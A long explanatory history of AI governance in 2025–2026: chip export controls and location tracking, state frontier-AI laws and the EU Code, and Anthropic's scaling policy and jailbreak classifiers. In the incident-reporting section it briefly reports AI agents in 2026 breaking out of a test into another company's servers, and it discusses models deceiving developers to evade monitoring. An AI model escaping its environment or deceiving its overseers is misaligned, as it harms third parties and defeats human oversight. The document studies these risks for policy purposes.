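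Most parts of the rule had precursors in research on compute, but by 2025 officials could copy many of them from their own earlier rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence that any particular paper influenced the rule. The newer idea was to use chips as leverage over how other countries protect them. Reviewers would consider "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient", according to the policy text quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

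The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to comply with it. The administration objected to the paperwork and to the second-class treatment of friendly countries. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

### Licences for a share of the proceeds

Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Export licences are supposed to depend on what a chip can do and who will use it, not on payments to the government.

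In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful. The January 2026 rule, which replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review, attached several conditions:

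- Sales could not delay American orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American users.
- Buyers had to screen their customers, and exporters had to disclose anyone who would use the chips remotely.
- The chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which let the government charge a 25 per cent import tariff. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the detour.)

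Tang and Tran estimated that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They doubted that American officials could check what happened to the chips after delivery.

Few of the chips approved for China arrived there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, and that none had shipped. In July, Li (2026) still called deliveries negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping these chips, but did not explain why.

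Beijing was also holding up deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. At that price, most of the chips in Hong Kong cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

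### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. The 2023 rule stopped exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether that included a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written. The bureau also claimed that the 2023 wording had always covered such rentals.

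A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s. The limit also applies to companies from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes and from Macau. Linked data centres count together. The seller must obtain evidence of who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the bureau presumes that the seller knew the limit would be exceeded. This is a stricter version of the customer checks that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed for cloud companies in 2023.

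The limit is low for a rule about training. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. A low limit makes it harder for customers to evade the rule by dividing one large job among many small rentals. Members of Tang and Tran's working group had suggested that regulators might need a threshold ten times lower if a job could be split among ten clusters. But the rule also affects Chinese companies that are far from training a leading model. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, and its text does not cover data centres inside the United States.

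The bureau also began to require licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The requirement brings back a small part of the Diffusion Rule for places where the risk of smuggling seems highest.

### Bills before Congress in December

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under investigation on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips. The company says it complies with export law.

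Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. None of the bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had succeeded in removing a bill that would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips.

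| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months; limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect when exported AI chips reach China or other restricted countries |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines, then apply US controls abroad |

### How a chip can show where it is

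Export officials traditionally check a chip's buyer before export and sometimes inspect the site afterwards. Smugglers have learned to evade these inspections. Allen, the CSIS researcher, told Congress about a case in which they put the serial numbers of servers already sent to China on other machines.

A chip can instead show roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. The main steps are:

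1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and a registry records where the chip is supposed to be.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents it from reusing an old answer.
4. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer after 3 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away.
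5. Officials investigate chips that answer too slowly for their registered location, or stop answering.

If a chip registered in Singapore is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a server in Singapore that queries it over fibre cannot get an answer in under 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, and relaying it through a box in Singapore doesn't help. But a thief who extracts the chip's key can defeat the system, and network delays can make a correctly registered chip look further away than it is. Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Tang and Tran describe early prototypes as accurate to a few hundred miles, which could cause false alarms near borders.

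CSET compared timed signals with satellite positioning, inventory software and three kinds of inspection. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026), one of the researchers explains that only timed signals and physical inspections met CSET's standards for security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

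The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but lets the department choose between software, hardware and periodic audits. A weak choice could leave the law with little effect. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need not be a surprise, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Eastland says the December version also accepts inventory monitoring, which CSET judged insecure.

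The idea came from earlier research. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described chips that sign statements with a secret key, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit called for tracking chips from the factory onwards. The think tank IAPS then applied the idea to smuggling in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which recommended timed signals and a registry, and found that software alone could probably verify location fairly cheaply. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group concerned with catastrophic risk, campaigned for it.

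Smuggling would have created demand for some kind of tracking anyway. American authorities were already hiding tracking devices in suspicious shipments, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The researchers probably contributed a method that keeps working after delivery and doesn't require an inspector at every site.

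Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location software, but gave no starting date.

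A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that a chip in Singapore might serve a regional American business or an intermediary with ties to China. Tracking therefore works better alongside the new customer checks than as a replacement for them.

### Estimating what reached China

The best estimates of chip smuggling start with documented cases and then try to add the undetected ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts chips in "H100-equivalents", which compare a chip's peak speed with an H100's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6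 million.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, so smuggled chips could make up from a fifth to more than half of China's total. Even a fifth would be a serious failure of enforcement. But the H200 licences approved by May 2026 covered more computing power than the median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025, so a change in licensing policy can matter as much as years of smuggling.

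CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these claims unreliable. Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and says that recent court cases involved less than half of 1 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure excludes chips that were not part of a court case.

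The controls on chipmaking machines have the clearest effect. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without them, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though Huawei had also obtained more than two million from TSMC through a shell company. The Dutch had blocked SMIC's first machine before CSET wrote about the subject, so its researchers can claim only part of the credit.

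The gap between American and Chinese models was much smaller than the gap in chips. AI Frontiers found the models fairly evenly matched on public benchmarks in mid-2025. It saw more signs of a chip shortage in deployment, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1. But reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips sat unused suggest that poor management was also to blame.

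### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and many commentators took the model's low cost as proof that the controls had failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's progress to better use of memory and artificial training data, and concludes that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint.

DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which it said it trained on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China until late 2023. V3 is therefore further evidence that the 2022 rule was too loose, and it cannot show what Chinese developers could do without good American chips.

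V3 was also less of a departure from the trend than it seemed. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

GPT-4, released 21 months before DeepSeek's V3, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, matching GPT-4 when V3 was released should have taken about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek did somewhat better than that, because V3 was also stronger than GPT-4.

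DeepSeek's results show that a country with fewer chips can follow closely behind the leaders, and that a training-compute threshold of 10^25 can miss a very capable model, but they don't show that compute has stopped mattering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", although he had an obvious interest in seeing them lifted. Later Chinese models may also have relied on the best hardware. A study of their published weights found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

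### Chips as something to trade

The H200 policy resembles one part of Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn's 2020 proposal, which was to keep China buying its best chips from democracies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales as good for the American "technology ecosystem". This approach requires China to be willing to buy, but Beijing limited imports and reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips as well. This is not quite a fair test of the 2020 proposal, because by then four years of controls had given China strong reasons to stop depending on foreign chips.

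Bargaining with chips can be compatible with the aims of researchers who wanted verified agreements on AI. A government that wants China to accept inspections or limits on training needs to offer something in return, and access to chips is an obvious candidate. But in the H200 deal, the United States obtained a tariff and protection for its own supply. The licence conditions did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or report large training runs. A concession already made for revenue is also harder to offer again in exchange for safety measures.

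The technology for verification has advanced further than the diplomacy. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, a version of the researchers' hardware proposals will become law, but its purpose will be to catch smugglers. Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location what it is training. Foster plans a further bill next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Chips that work only with permission could help to enforce an international limit on training, but China is unlikely to accept them while only Washington can grant that permission.

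## 2025 to 2026: company frameworks become legal duties

Between September 2025 and July 2026, after Biden's executive order had been revoked, three American states put its threshold of 10^26 operations into law and combined it with scaling policies, the other idea from AI strategy research. A developer that has trained a model above the threshold and has enough revenue must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice applies a similar duty above 10^25 FLOP.

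### Four texts compared

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only a "large" frontier developer must have a framework, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

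New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definitions. All three laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

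The European Commission calls the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act, so a developer that refuses to sign must meet the Act's duties in some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
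|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Published July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the framework | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Contents of the framework | Ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights and internal use | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Measurable capability tiers, safeguards for each, forecasts of when models will reach the next tier, and how the developer decides whether to proceed |
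| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties | Independent audit every year | Independent evaluators get access to models |
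| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, whichever is higher |

### One developer, four sets of duties

Suppose that in 2028, when all these rules apply, the developer of the invented model fine-tunes it until its total training compute reaches 1.035 × 10^26 operations. The company has $20 billion in annual revenue and sells the model in Europe and all three states.

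The company's European duties begin first, because it must notify the Commission when it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. It must finish its framework within four weeks of that notice. While the model trains, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of compute. Before release it makes a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the risks it identifies must always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company then sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

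In the United States, the company must publish its framework on its website. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, it must send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. New York and Illinois also require it to register its owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. In Illinois, an auditor with no financial interest in the company checks its compliance each year and can read the unredacted documents. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

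The duty to report incidents is narrow. Under the three state laws, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's servers, much as agents did in the summer of 2026, and nobody gets hurt. The developer has to report this only if the damage is enormous or the model deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. State officials may therefore never hear of the near misses they could learn most from. The EU Code does at least list near misses among the reasons for a developer to review its framework.

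A start-up that trained the same model but had only $300 million in revenue would not need a framework in any of the three states. It would still have to publish a short report on each new model and report critical incidents to the state. But the main penalty clauses of all three laws apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the start-up ignored these duties.

For the large company, a $1 million penalty is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $600 million. Operating in New York or Illinois without registering costs $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. The state penalties alone are too small to change a decision about a valuable model, although a public lawsuit by an attorney general might embarrass the company into complying.

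### From company practice to statute

In the law's findings, California's legislators credit the major developers with voluntarily establishing frontier AI frameworks as an "industry best practice", but complain that not all developers report consistently enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) supports the complaint. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had promised one at the Seoul summit under its old name, Zhipu AI.

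This passes the fourth test of influence, which is whether officials credit the source, but the legislators credited the companies and did not mention METR. The link to METR is indirect, through Anthropic, which acknowledged METR's help in 2023.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an expert working group prepared a report for him on frontier AI, which became the immediate impetus for SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 within about a month of the final report, which emphasised transparency. The law cites the report twice. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

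Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company gave up little by doing so, because it already published a framework and the law would also bind its rivals. Industry opposition was more visible in New York, where Leading the Future later campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act.

The New York legislature had passed its own version in June 2025. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to replace much of the text with language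 from California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. MultiState notes that the final version kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lowered the fines and left out the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

New York's findings now repeat California's sentence about industry best practice almost word for word. Illinois modelled its law on both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Because the New York and Illinois laws are adaptations of California's, the three laws are not independent signs of the researchers' influence.

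Illinois's annual audit is the first that any state has required of AI developers. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the legislation as bipartisan. California seems to have considered annual audits too. LegiPlex's summary of SB 53, apparently based on an earlier version, includes them, but the enacted law does not.

Researchers had a much more direct part in the EU Code. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the chairs' statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. Yoshua Bengio, who had recommended if-then commitments in *Science* in 2024, was one of the chairs, and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. The Code also refers developers to RAND's report on securing model weights. The experts' names are on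 the title page, so the Code meets the test of participation in drafting more clearly than most other rules in this history.

The AI Act already required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Code would have covered the same ground whoever wrote it. The experts' contribution was more likely its structure: capability tiers, safeguards for each tier and a decision about whether to proceed. That structure is so similar to the companies' policies that the FAR.AI talk treats the Code's "safety and security frameworks" as another name for them. METR (2025) later published a free template for such a framework, drawn mainly from the Code and partly from its own survey of company policies.

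Not every developer accepted the result. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

### What the laws leave out

In 2023, METR proposed that developers name the capabilities their safeguards could not handle, and stop if a model reached them before the safeguards improved. A hypothetical developer with an absurdly high threshold can show how much of this became law. It would strengthen its safeguards only when its model could coach a schoolchild through making a biological weapon in a weekend.

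California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds but does not limit how high they can be, so setting very high thresholds is probably legal. The law does not require the developer to stop training or hold back a release. It does require the developer to follow its own framework, which makes a promise to pause in that framework enforceable. The developer can withdraw the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave up much of its pause commitment in 2026, after the law had taken effect.

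New York's law also gives the state no express power to choose thresholds or order a halt, though the state can make rules to implement the law and may ask for more reporting or publication. The law does forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is a little like the licence that some researchers wanted in 2023, but it depends on the company's paperwork and payments, so a developer could meet it even if its model were dangerous.

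Illinois also leaves the thresholds to developers and has no pause requirement. Auditors must assess a developer's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied, but they do not have to judge whether its thresholds are sensible. A developer that applied the schoolchild threshold consistently could therefore pass.

The EU Code comes closer to the original proposal. Developers still define their own capability tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers must also justify the tiers and include a safety margin. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is a conditional pause that covers development as well as release, although the company makes the first judgement.

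The Code lets developers update their frameworks if they explain the changes and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET therefore goes too far in arguing that developers cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release because they define their criteria in advance. It is better protection that the AI Office sees their reasoning and the Commission can now evaluate a model and restrict its sale.

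The Code requires an estimate of each systemic risk, though a word such as "moderate" is enough. The early scaling policies contained no estimates of risk.

The state laws may also discourage strong promises, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking a promise to pause but not for never making one. The effect is probably small, since the maximum penalty is $1 million or $3 million per violation, but the risk gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

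Legislators had good reasons not to write particular thresholds into law. Even Holden Karnofsky thought in 2024 that it was too early to do so, and tests of dangerous capabilities change faster than statutes. These reasons do not explain why the states left out any duty to stop, because a law can require developers to halt at thresholds they set themselves, as the EU Code roughly does.

### Washington and the states

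Congress can override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois passed its own AI law about seven months later.

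Newsom had encouraged other states to copy California. In a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes, he defended the state's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". (SB 53 itself overrides any local rules on catastrophic risk that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.)

All three laws let a developer follow federal rules instead. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, and the federal rules must be at least roughly as strict. New York also requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Trump's voluntary testing order of June 2026 and the White House accord of September do not meet that condition because neither is binding.

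Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a national standard in practice. This is plausible for the framework, since a company has little reason to write a different one for each state. But one act of Congress could replace all three laws with something weaker.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in December 2026. Outsiders could learn little about how the law was working, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives both, must begin producing anonymised summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

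The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce. Accounting firms may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from developers.

California's Department of Technology must also advise legislators every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model falls under the definition. The legislature can ignore the advice, which would leave the threshold at 10^26.

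## 2025 to 2026: the frameworks meet dangerous capabilities

For 20 months, Anthropic's scaling policy described safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that did not yet exist. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards, the first time it had raised its protections because a model had come near one of its capability thresholds.

The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was still far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4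 had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had.

That was enough because Anthropic had shifted the burden of proof in October 2024. According to Anthropic's changelog, the second version of its policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to apply the safeguards, which is roughly what critics of the 2023 version had asked for.

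Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy as its models approached the threshold. In October 2024 it dropped its sixfold safety margin, after admitting that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders, and any insiders working for a foreign state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to provide that access than a theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but the policy did not bind Anthropic very tightly if the company could narrow a standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

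### What Anthropic built

Someone making a biological weapon would need a model's help over a long period, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on one question after another. Its main defence consists of separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that check users' prompts and the main model's answers in real time. Anthropic developed them in four steps:

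1. Staff sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly harmless ones, and acceptable ones that come close to the danger.
2. They generated artificial prompts and answers of each sort.
3. They trained the classifiers to block the prohibited ones and let the rest through.
4. When somebody finds a jailbreak that works, a language model writes many variations of it, and staff retrain the classifiers on these, within days or weeks.

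At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors examined conversations afterwards. Outsiders could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One requires two people to authorise access, and a less common one limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights of the invented model with 500 billion parameters take up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. With a limit of one megabyte per second (also an invented figure), the theft would take more than 11 days, giving the defenders that long to notice it.

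Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, wrote a year later that the company would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like it. He explained this mostly as a matter of coordination between teams that had other priorities. They had to build the classifiers into products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and get the partners that host Anthropic's models to run the same checks. A published goal with the leadership's support made it harder for any of these teams to put the work off.

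Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, but he describes a specific mechanism and admits its drawbacks. He was unsure whether the classifiers had been worth the effort, and worried that focusing on the model weights had drawn staff away from routine security. Anthropic notes that some other companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have reached the same solution independently because they shared the same worry. The policy probably made Anthropic's defences earlier and stronger, but the company might have built something comparable without it.

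### The grey zone

METR's 2023 proposal assumed that developers could tell when their models had become dangerous. Anthropic found that it could not show whether the risk was low or high, a situation Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use these tests to show that the models are safe, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and developers have released stronger models by the time such trials finish.

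In a hypothetical trial, 50 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. Nine (18 per cent) succeed with the model and five (10 per cent) without it. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of about 21 percentage points. A developer could not use this result to reassure the public or persuade a rival to stop.

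How a company resolves such doubts depends on the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed. In May 2025 the consequences were moderate, mainly extra computing and some annoyed customers, and Anthropic chose caution. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

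Anthropic made one of those decisions on 10 February 2026, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it changed the policy and abolished the threshold.

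Anthropic responded to the pressure mostly by making it less burdensome for the company when a model crossed a threshold. It could also have relieved the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed one.

### Version 3.0 and its predecessor

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that the old version ignored a collective action problem: if one developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund compared the two versions for GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

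| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | No training or deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required above the weapons threshold | Anthropic will keep or improve them whatever rivals do |
| Security against state hackers | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic will fund experimental research on security |
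| Automated AI research | Two thresholds; the lower one requires a case that the company has reduced the risks | One threshold, at which AI would double the pace of progress; the case is now a recommendation |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Separate threshold, with monitoring described in Risk Reports |
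| Risk Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall assessment every three to six months, including some internal models |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals, with published progress but no duty to stop if the company misses them |
| Outside review | Some expert input | Compulsory only for reports on "highly capable" models that omit important information |

This policy defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The first promise is unlikely to matter in a close race, and the second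 does not apply if even one competitor with such a model lacks a strong safety case.

The old commitment was less strict than its reputation. Version 2.2 let Anthropic use interim measures to reduce the risk if ASL-3 safeguards were not ready in time. Since October 2024, the company had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold without such safeguards.

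Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy does not require it to.

In July Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research again. Under the new wording, a model that doubles the speed of research does not cross the threshold if a chip shortage halves that speed at the same time, leaving progress at its old rate. Anthropic wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and this definition excludes false alarms, but AI could also take over much of a company's research without crossing the threshold.

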